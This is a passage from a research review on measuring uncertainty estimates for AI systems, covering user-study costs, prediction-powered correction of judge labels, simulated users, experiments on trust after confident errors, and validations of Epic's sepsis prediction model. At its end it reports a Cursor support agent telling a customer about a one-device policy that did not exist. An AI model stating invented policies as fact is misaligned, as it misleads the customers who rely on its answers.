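| Best possible score at that level of reliance | 82% | 80% |
| Reliance loss | 0 points | 2 points |
| Discrimination loss | 6 points | 2 points |

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions. People with display A followed the AI exactly as often as an ideal user would, but they were poor at choosing which questions to follow it on. Telling them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not fix that. People with display B followed the AI too often but still got more answers right than people with display A.

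Guo and colleagues use this approach to criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Under that definition, someone who accepts an answer with an accurate 90% confidence is counted as making a mistake if the answer turns out to be wrong. Their own definition compares how often the person follows the AI with how often an ideal user would.

Researchers can calculate the ideal user's score before a full study, using the AI's estimates and a small sample of unaided human answers. In the example, the most that participants could gain is four points, so they would have to achieve three-quarters of that for a study to show a three-point gain. If they could gain at most one point, there would be little reason to run the study. In one analysis, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found that the details of each case contained useful information that people's decisions had missed,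 but that the explanations alone offered little of it.

The same calculation shows that a benchmark leaves out what the user already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that benchmark performance reflects the value of a model's output on its own, when used optimally. For someone who receives help, what matters is the combined value of the output and their own knowledge. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes a similar approach and measures what information in human decisions the AI has not used, and vice versa.

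Guo and colleagues' framework suits advice better than conversation. Its ideal user can only choose between two finished answers, whereas a person talking to a chatbot may reach a third. The framework also requires people to answer before they see the AI's reply, which may make them think harder than usual.

### What a large enough study would cost

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose people make the right decision 70% of the time with one uncertainty method and 73% with another. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% level. The number of independent decisions needed for each method is

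(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550.

Decisions by the same person are correlated, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes 20 decisions and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the number of decisions must rise by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 10,300 decisions, or 515 people, for each method. Eight methods would need 4,120 people. Testing all 28 pairs of methods with the usual strict correction for multiple comparisons would roughly double this number.

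Detecting a difference of six points would require only about 124 people per method. Guo and colleagues describe an example experiment with 100 people per group and 20 decisions each. Under the assumptions here, a study of that size could reliably detect a difference of about seven points.

Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and charges academic customers a 33.3% fee (*What is your pricing?*). Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' real task took about 10 minutes to make 24 decisions and complete some questionnaires, so 20 simple decisions might also take 10 minutes and cost $2 per person at the minimum rate, before the fee.

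| Illustrative test | Participants | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One method, 10 minutes per person | 515 | $1,370 |
| Eight methods, 10 minutes per person | 4,120 | $10,990 |
| Eight methods, 30 minutes per person | 4,120 | $32,960 |
| Automated benchmark, 1,000 questions | 0 | about $20 |

A company would pay a higher fee on Prolific, which would raise the second price to about $11,770. CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing* lists a 25% fee for academic customers of Connect, a competing platform, which would lower the second price to $10,300 at the same rate of pay. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision would raise the price on Prolific to about $18,700. Specialists cost far more. At an assumed $150 an hour, ten minutes of a doctor's time costs $25, so 4,120 doctors would cost $103,000 before fees, and it might not be possible to recruit that many.

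The benchmark price is based on 11 answers to each question, one to mark and ten to measure agreement. Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 answers with small models in 30 minutes on a graphics card, so generating 11,000 answers for 1,000 questions would take 5.5 hours. Assuming the card costs $2 an hour and a language model marks answers for one cent each, the total is $21. Most methods can use the same answers, so testing eight methods costs little more than testing one.

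Excluding researchers' time, the automated test is thus about 500 times cheaper than the 10-minute study. But $11,000 is not prohibitive for a research project. Wu and colleagues recruited 2,976 people, and Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151, so cost alone doesn't explain why nobody has published a comparison of eight methods with ordinary users. A developer who tries 50 versions of a method in a month, however, won't test each one on people, because that would cost almost $70,000.

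Researchers can save money by showing each participant several methods on different questions. Differences in ability between people then largely cancel out. Under the same assumptions, comparing two methods this way takes about 320 people in total instead of 1,030. However, a bad experience with one method may affect how people treat the next.

### Correcting automated labels with a few human ones

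Cheaper compromises use a small amount of human data to check or correct a large amount of automated data. One is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name. People label a small random sample of the data that also has automated labels. The method uses this sample to estimate the error in the automated labels, then subtracts that error from the automated result.

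Suppose a language model judges 2,000 answers and marks 77% of them correct. People label a random 200 of these and find 140 correct, or 70%. On the same 200, the judge marked 152 correct, or 76%, because it accepted 18 wrong answers and rejected six correct ones. The judge therefore overestimates accuracy by about six points, and the corrected estimate is 77 − 6 = 71%.

| Source of the estimate | Accuracy | 95% margin |
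|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 2,000 answers | 77% | ±1.8 points |
| People only, 200 answers | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Judge corrected with people's labels | 71% | ±5.1 points |

The judge's own result looks the most precise but is probably wrong. The corrected result uses 200 human labels and is as precise as one from about 310 human labels alone, so the method saves around 110. With a better judge, one that disagreed with people on only 4% of answers and made equal numbers of errors in each direction, 200 human labels would give the same precision as about 720 alone.

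Correcting accuracy for a judge's errors does not correct AUROC. In the five-answer example, a judge that wrongly rejects one right answer always lowers measured accuracy from 60% to 40%, but it can raise or lower AUROC depending on which answer it rejects.

Researchers therefore have to calculate a separate correction for each uncertainty method, using the same score they report. Suppose the judge's labels for all 2,000 answers give method A an AUROC of 0.74 and method B 0.76. On the 200 answers that people also labelled, method A scores 0.82 with human labels and 0.75 with the judge's, while method B scores 0.77 with both. The corrected scores are 0.81 for A (0.74 + 0.07) and 0.76 for B (0.76 + 0), so A now ranks above B. The corrections also have sampling error, which researchers can estimate by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the answers. With 200 human labels, this error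 may be as large as the difference between two good methods.

Ilia and Aziz found that judges' errors also distort other scores for selective prediction, so replacing AUROC with one of those would not avoid the problem.

Prediction-powered inference can bring a benchmark score closer to the score human labels would give, but it cannot show that a higher score helps users, because the people involved only mark answers and don't use the estimates to make decisions.

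### Simulated users

Another compromise is to have a language model play the user. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write long answers with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". The training rewarded texts that helped a simulated reader give calibrated answers to related questions. This approach tests what a reader concludes from the text instead of the model's own numbers. In evaluations that included people, the trained model was better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

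The human check is important because the model might have learned only to suit another language model. But the check measured readers' forecasts, so it doesn't show whether those readers would have made better decisions about what to accept or verify.

Simulated users have done less well in conversation. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients, for example, did not predict well how real people performed. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their recorded conversations, the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions rose by more than 0.20. A simulator may therefore need data from real people doing a similar task, which limits the savings for a new task.

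Simulated users may also be too much alike. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the average similarity among answers suspected of coming from chatbots was 0.54, compared with 0.35 among the other participants' answers. The suspected cases were workers using chatbots to answer for them, not simulations designed to imitate a variety of people, but a simulator could have the same fault. Warren and colleagues' interviewees understood "85%" in several ways. If every simulated reader takes it as the probability that the answer is right, the simulation will miss the misunderstandings that a display needs to prevent.

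Researchers can correct simulated decisions with a sample of real ones, just as they correct a judge's labels. With the best weighting and an unlimited number of simulated decisions, the number of real decisions needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real decisions. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of people needed per method from 515 to about 386, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to about 98. Without the weighting, adding simulated decisions with a correlation below 0.5 would usually make the estimate worse than using the real decisions alone.

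### Benchmarks first, then people

Staged testing saves money by comparing many methods on a benchmark and then having people try only the few that remain. With two remaining methods and a group that sees answers without estimates, the illustrative study would need 1,545 people and cost about $4,100. Buçinca and colleagues, who warn against proxy tasks, accept that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow innovation, and they call for cheaper tests that correctly predict the results of real use.

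Screening methods with a benchmark first risks removing the one that would have helped people most. If benchmark scores were unrelated to users' results, the three highest-scoring methods out of eight would include the best one for users only 38% of the time, compared with about 80% if the two correlated at 0.7. Nobody knows the real correlation, so a developer cannot tell how risky this screening is.

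Researchers can reduce this risk by screening methods for their intended use. If a company sends doubtful answers to a human checker, researchers can calculate the total cost of checks and missed errors for each method, using labels that people have partly verified. If users know something about the subject, researchers can collect a few hundred unaided answers and calculate how much each method would help an ideal user. They can then drop any method that offers such a user almost nothing, even if its ECE is excellent.

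They can also include one low-scoring method in the final stage alongside the finalists, which adds about $1,370 to the illustrative study. If that method helps people as much as the finalists do, the benchmark is a poor filter for that task. If many studies made this comparison using the same scores and similar tasks, their results would gradually show how well benchmarks predict users' decisions, and no single laboratory would have to test 20 methods at once.

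Even a well-run final-stage user study usually lasts minutes, so participants leave before seeing many of the system's mistakes. It can show which uncertainty estimate helps people when they first use the system, but not the effects of repeated errors, which take longer to appear.

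## Experiments on trust after confident errors

Averaging users' decisions over a whole session can hide what they learn during it. Suppose two uncertainty methods each give high confidence to five wrong answers out of 60. One method's five errors come early in the session, and the other's come at the end. Both methods get the same benchmark scores, but users of the first make most of their decisions after they have seen it be confidently wrong.

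### Five bad answers in a betting game

Dhuliawala and colleagues designed a betting game to measure how confident errors affect users' trust. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer to an invented question, along with its confidence, and bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. They then learned the outcome. Each person did this 60 times.

A control group of 39 people saw only ordinary answers from the AI. About 70% of these were right, and the right ones usually had higher confidence than the wrong ones. Another 30 people saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary answers. A third group of 40 saw the same sequence, except that the five unusual answers were right and had confidence between 10% and 40%.

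People who had seen the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, and 78% of their bets were correct. The control group bet 7 cents on average, and 89% of its bets were correct. After the five unusual answers, people who had seen the confident errors earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 4.2 cents for the group that had seen underconfident right answers and 5.2 cents for the control group.

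Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of a bet as a sign of trust in the AI. But participants could also bet that an answer was wrong, so someone who was sure the AI had made a mistake would bet a lot. A smaller bet therefore shows that people were less sure how to read the confidence figure, so bet size is closer to a measure of trust in the uncertainty estimate than of trust in the answers.

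Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust more than underconfident right answers do. Their evidence for this difference is weaker than their evidence that both do harm. They report that the group shown confident errors and the group shown underconfident right answers each differed significantly from the control group, but they report no direct test between the two, and the two groups' later earnings differed by only 0.2 cents.

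The design may also explain part of the asymmetry. Among the ordinary answers, about 26% had confidence above 70% and were all correct, while about 17% had confidence below 40% and were all wrong. The confident errors therefore cast doubt on high confidence scores, which appeared more often than low ones in the rest of the game.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. In a further test with 62 people, the AI answered trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. If a chatbot is confidently wrong about medicine, users may therefore also trust its answers about law less, even if its confidence is reliable there.

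### How the damage grows and what recovers

Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the game with between one and nine confident errors, using groups of 27 to 39 people.

| Confident errors | Later earnings per question (cents) | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct bets, to question 40 | Correct bets, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% |
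| 1 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant. Bets fell further with three and five errors and then levelled off, while earnings kept falling. The groups were small, which probably explains why three errors seem to have cost people less than one did.

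The amounts people bet hardly recovered, and after question 40 those who had seen five or more errors still bet at least a cent less than the control group. Their judgement seems to have recovered better, since the share of correct bets in the group with nine errors rose from 72% to 84%. Dhuliawala and colleagues take this rise as a sign that people adapted.

Much of that rise may come from how the averages were calculated, because the figures up to question 40 seem to include the confident errors. If people judged 92% of the 31 ordinary answers correctly and all nine confident errors wrongly, their average would be 71%, even if the errors had no lasting effect. The earnings are better evidence of recovery because they leave out nearly all the confident errors. Someone who bets 5.8 cents and is right 84% of the time earns about 3.9 cents per question. The group with nine errors earned only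 2.9 cents per question over the whole later period, so it probably did worse than this at first and improved towards the end.

The results for five errors also aren't fully consistent. The table gives 86% and 90% correct bets, while the main comparison gives 78%. It is therefore unclear how much people's judgement suffered in the long run, but bets were smaller in both sets of results.

### Similar calibration but different trust

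The groups saw confidence figures with almost the same expected calibration error (ECE). Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to the small number of unusual answers, but it is also partly due to how ECE is calculated. In ordinary rounds, high-confidence answers were always right, so the AI was underconfident about them. Suppose a bin holds eight right answers with an average confidence of 0.75. Its accuracy is 100%, so the gap is 0.25. Two wrong answers with the same confidence would alarm a user, but they lower the accuracy to 80% and the gap to 0.05, which improves the score.

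The Brier score and AUROC don't have this problem. The next table gives their expected values over all 60 questions, calculated from the ranges that Dhuliawala and colleagues used to generate the answers. They print the ECE values as percentages (0.29%), but the same ranges imply that the values are proportions.

| What the group saw | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Later earnings per question (cents) |
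|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers only | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 5.2 |
| Five underconfident right answers | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 4.2 |
| Five confident errors | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 4.0 |

The group that earned the least had the best ECE. Ranking the three groups by Brier score or AUROC gives the same order as ranking them by earnings. Three groups are too few to show that these scores predict trust in general, but the experiment is stronger evidence against ECE than against benchmark scores as a whole.

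Scores of this kind do not depend on the order of the answers. The confident errors cost people about 1.2 cents on each of the 45 later questions, or 54 cents in all. If the errors had come at questions 56 to 60, the scores would have been the same, but there would have been no later questions to affect. Dhuliawala and colleagues always put the errors after the tenth question, so they did not test whether early errors do more damage than errors made after a long good record.

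A person's history helped to predict their next bet. A statistical model that used only the displayed confidence missed the actual bet by 2.9 cents on average, while one that also used the person's history missed by 2.0 cents. The most useful part of the history was the person's average bet so far. That average reflects how cautious the person is as well as what the AI has done, so the improvement does not all come from learning.

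### Telling users that the figures are wrong

A developer who knows that a model is overconfident could warn its users. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested such warnings with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants named the city, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and each group had 42 people. Its accuracy was 70% in every group, while people alone averaged about 65%.

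Everyone practised on 10 photographs and then judged 30 more without feedback. In the first experiment, people received no feedback during practice either. In the second, 126 new participants were told whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and learned the right answers during practice.

| AI's average confidence | Adopted AI's advice, no warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Adopted AI's advice, with warning and feedback | Gain in accuracy, with warning and feedback |
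|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without the warning and feedback, only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence was miscalibrated, and both groups trusted the AI about as much as the calibrated group did. With the warning and feedback, about three-quarters noticed. People then followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their accuracy did not improve significantly.

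After being warned that the AI was overconfident, Li and colleagues' participants lost trust in its answers, although these were as accurate as before. An ideal user who learned that the confidence figures were ten points too high would have subtracted ten and kept using the AI. The wording of the warning may have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. Participants also received the warning along with feedback on every practice question, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The two experiments recruited people separately, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each.

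In both experiments, underconfidence reduced people's accuracy at least as much as overconfidence did. In the betting game, by contrast, confident errors did slightly more harm. But Li and colleagues shifted all the confidence figures by a similar amount, whereas the betting game used a short run of extreme failures. A consistent bias may go unnoticed and lead people to misjudge many answers a little, while a striking failure changes how they read every later figure.

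Exaggerated confidence helped in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments but not here, probably because this AI was only about five points better than people alone.

### Adjusting the assistance to the user's trust

Another approach keeps the confidence figures the same and changes what else the user sees. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had participants solve 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, participants learned the outcome and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses based on lists of symptoms.

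Trust predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust also depended on what each doctor had just seen, so the same confidence figure could sway one doctor too much and another too little.

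The researchers then had the assistant argue for its answer when a user's trust was below 5, and give reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both changes reduced mistaken reliance and made decisions more accurate at those moments. Giving the same explanations all the time was less useful and sometimes did harm. A forced ten-second pause also helped people who trusted the assistant too much, but a message that it was "thinking" did not help people who trusted it too little.

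In a smaller test, 60 people worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose confidence was based on agreement among ten samples. When trust was very low or very high and the person disagreed with the model, 68% of final decisions were right with the adjusted help and 58% without it. But explanations can change how often people reach very low or very high trust, so the decisions compared may differ between the two groups in other ways.

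In normal use, people don't rate their trust after each answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the AI's confidence and recent accuracy, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported in new sessions. None of their methods detected very high or very low trust well, so for now an assistant would have to ask users how much they trust it.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

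Participants in the betting game and in *Adjust for Trust* learned each outcome immediately. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this immediate feedback affects trust. Psychology students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time, or a mixture of the two, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

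| Model's first four answers | Unsure, outcomes revealed | Unsure, outcomes hidden | Sure, outcomes revealed | Sure, outcomes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The table shows how often the model persuaded students in the fifth conversation. "Unsure" and "sure" describe students' confidence in their own answer to that conversation's question. In the "sure" columns, the students' answer was right and the model argued for a wrong one. Students who learned the outcomes relied much less on a model that had been wrong four times. Among students who did not learn them, the model's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it.

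Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback only for the "sure" columns. The other two columns come from separate experiments but show the same pattern. They did not display confidence figures, so their results concern persuasively argued wrong answers in general and do not isolate the effect of stated confidence. They also found that trust was high at first and fell when people saw errors. People may therefore trust a new chatbot before it has proved reliable.

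Students who saw no outcomes were still somewhat aware of the errors. Afterwards, they rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but their final decisions did not reflect this difference.

### What a seven-minute game can exaggerate or hide

Revealing every outcome exaggerates how quickly people notice confident errors, and it may also exaggerate how easily they regain trust. Participants in the betting game learned when the AI's later answers were right, but real users may hear only about failures. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and ten wrong ones, and the user later discovers five of the wrong ones but confirms only nine of the right ones. The user may then think the chatbot is right 64% of the time (9 out of 14). According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), earlier work by Lu and Yin found that people with limited feedback use rules of thumb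 that can make them rely on an AI too much or too little.

The betting game lasted 6.7 minutes on average, about seven seconds per question, so the five bad answers took roughly half a minute and were still fresh in participants' minds when the next answers appeared. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer breaks between uses could weaken such strong feelings, in which case the short session would exaggerate how long distrust lasts. But participants had to continue to question 60, whereas a real user can quit after two bad answers, so the game could not measure how many people would have stopped using the product.

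Because the questions were invented, a misleading confidence figure probably mattered more to participants than it would to someone who knows the subject. However, participants could not recognise an answer as absurd. A pharmacist who sees a chatbot recommend ten times the normal dose with 95% confidence can spot the error without waiting for feedback, and she may lose more trust than someone who loses a bet on a fictional question.

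The five confident errors also came in a row, which would be extremely unlikely for a well-calibrated system if its errors were scattered at random. Such a run is more plausible when a model has learned something false and a user asks several questions about the same topic.

### Studies over days and weeks

Longer studies with real models have had mixed results. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests and explains code. After a lecture that showed both correct and incorrect suggestions, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the students then spent ten days adding a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines, 39% reported a further rise and 37% a fall.

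In Shah and colleagues' study, students' average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 3.08 to 3.15 on a five-point scale during the project, because large increases and decreases in trust nearly cancelled out. Over half of the students whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code, and over half of those whose trust rose mentioned correct code. These students could run the code, so they had more feedback than most chatbot users. The study had no comparison group, and the students' growing experience with the program may also have affected their trust.

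Where outcomes are harder to check, trust may grow with use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. Confidence in AI-assisted solutions to one complex problem rose from 63.6% to 93.8%, without a matching improvement in people's ability to solve or verify it themselves. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a language model, a task that usually has no single right answer, and their trust rose by 0.11 points per exchange on a seven-point scale. Neither study varied the model's errors, so neither can show how a run of confident mistakes would affect trust.

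*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to conditions over a longer period, but it measured trust only at the end and related it to emotional dependence instead of errors. To compare uncertainty methods over weeks, researchers would have to give groups of users the same model with different confidence figures, record which errors each person discovered, and count how many people stopped using the model.

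## Failures of deployed systems and their long-run cost

Experiments that last minutes or weeks do not show what happens when an organisation buys a system and uses it for years. The dispute over the cost of user studies is largely about that longer period. Devic and colleagues respond to the objection that user studies would slow innovation. They accept that benchmarks are cheaper but call the long-term cost of deploying methods that erode trust or worsen decisions "arguably far greater". They give no figure for either cost, and their main example is a sepsis warning system used in hospitals.

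### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. The model was a regression formula with fixed weights. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against patient records at the University of Michigan's hospital system, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

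| Group | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Sepsis with an alert | 843 |
| Sepsis without an alert | 1,709 |
| Sepsis with an alert but no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring uplift, because clinicians had already treated most of the other alerted sepsis patients in time. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the patients the model missed also received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor timely treatment. The model therefore flagged only about a fifth of the patients whom clinicians were slow to treat, and staff would have had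 to assess 38 alerted patients to find one such patient.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes most of the gap between claimed and actual accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

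The timing matters because the model's inputs included signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later test in which the model was right 62% of the time on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers used only predictions made before a blood culture was ordered, the model gave higher risk scores to just 53% of the patients who developed sepsis. A score that rises after the doctor suspects sepsis can look accurate in a benchmark without giving the doctor any new information.

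Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's director of nursing said that its model alerted for 27% fewer patients than a common older rule and was more sensitive. This comparison came from Epic's own analysis, but if it holds, even a poor model may be an improvement for a hospital that would otherwise use that rule.

### How clinicians responded

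Devic and colleagues write that clinicians and nurses trusted the system so little that they tried to minimise its role in decisions. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), one of the works they cite, reports that where remote staff monitored the alerts, nurses on the wards covered the video camera to limit interruptions. This anecdote concerns disruption and does not measure trust. Gichoya and colleagues attribute it to the 2021 validation, which was a retrospective study of patient records.

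In the best-documented response, the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the validation was published. Nurses had complained of too many alerts soon after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The study did not assess whether the alerts were right. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been accurate, and the hospital may have paused the alerts because of the workload.

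In interviews for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent work or concerned a patient the team was already checking for sepsis. Only the first reason suggests distrust. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites earlier research in which staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of the alerts in 2023. Mirugwe attributes this low rate to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model's errors.

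UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado, kept the alerts but changed who received them. The Colorado Sun (2023) describes a control centre where intensive-care nurses each watch up to 500 patients. When an alert arrives, a nurse checks the patient's chart or looks into the room by camera, and contacts the bedside team only if the alert seems to need action. AONL's *UC Health uses remote nurses to monitor AI-driven sepsis alerts* repeats UCHealth's own estimate that this saves 375 lives a year. The estimate is for the nurses and the software together, but it suggests that a hospital can benefit from alerts that are often false if it pays someone to filter them.

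Poor accuracy did not end the model's use either. Gichoya and colleagues describe the model as withdrawn, but Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original version. Nurses rarely choose their hospital's software, so if they distrust it, they may ignore its alerts long before the hospital stops using it. Staff may also fail to notice how poor a system is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge calibration across a whole population.

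### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Three evaluations from 2026 all found a high AUROC when each hospital stay counts once, but their results for individual predictions were less consistent.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had deployed the new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of it at Mass General Brigham, which recorded the model's scores without showing them to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also reports a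 silent test, at three hospitals near Boston, but without training the model locally.

| Evaluation | AUROC, per stay | AUROC, per prediction | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) | 14.5% |

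The new version clearly improved on the old one, which had an AUROC per stay of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four health systems. It also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong, Currey and colleagues used only predictions from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold chosen at one could work badly elsewhere. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

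The way researchers count predictions can hide the burden of false alarms. In the per-stay analysis, Tuttle and colleagues took each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, which left out any earlier false alarms for those patients. For every other patient, they took the highest score from the whole stay, but half of these patients left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. The per-stay figures imply about six false alerts for each true one, while the per-prediction figures imply 24. When Tuttle and colleagues muted repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, an early false alarm could silence a later true alert, and the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53.

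The score also depended on how sepsis was defined. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 with the definition used to train the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 with two others in official use. The ECE was 0.05, which would look good on a trivia benchmark. But only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, so predicting a 2.9% risk for every patient would have given a better ECE.

None of the three evaluations tested whether the new version helps patients. Mirugwe reports that a study at several hospitals linked another sepsis system, TREWS, to fewer deaths and faster antibiotics. He gives much of the credit to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS, but acknowledges that it also differs from Epic's model in its training data, its target and the support it received from hospitals.

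### What testing before release could have caught

Researchers found that the first version had low accuracy without recruiting any users. They used stored records, a better definition of sepsis and a rule that excluded predictions made too late to help. Epic or its customers could have done the same before switching on the alerts. The case is therefore better evidence for realistic benchmarks, which Devic and colleagues also recommend, than for user studies.

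Running the model silently would have revealed more, including how many alerts each ward should expect, at little extra cost. But a hospital needs a live trial to learn whether nurses will act on those alerts. Epic's director of nursing praised the health system MetroHealth for validating the model and then trying it in practice.

Devic and colleagues also attribute the model's failure partly to distribution shift. Wong, Currey and colleagues list limited generalisability among the likely causes, but they also list the choice of labels and the use of antibiotics as an input. Testing on data from another hospital would not have corrected a bad definition of sepsis if that hospital had used the same one.

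The comparison with language models is limited because Epic's model gave a risk score rather than written answers, so there was no fluent text to make a wrong prediction persuasive. Nobody compared uncertainty methods, either. The score did resemble a confidence estimate in that staff had to choose a threshold for acting on it, and the low AUROC meant that no threshold worked well. A calibrated figure of 12% beside each alert might have stopped staff from reading the alert as a diagnosis, but it would not have helped the 1,709 patients who had no alert.

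The example also lacks the main figure needed to support the claim about long-run cost. The studies count missed cases and alerts, but they don't estimate how the original model affected deaths, staff hours or spending compared with what hospitals would have used instead.

### Confident errors from language models

In April 2025, the code editor Cursor logged customers out when they switched computers. An automated support agent told one of them that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and some customers announced online that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised, and the company began to label support emails written by AI. It did not publish the number of cancellations.

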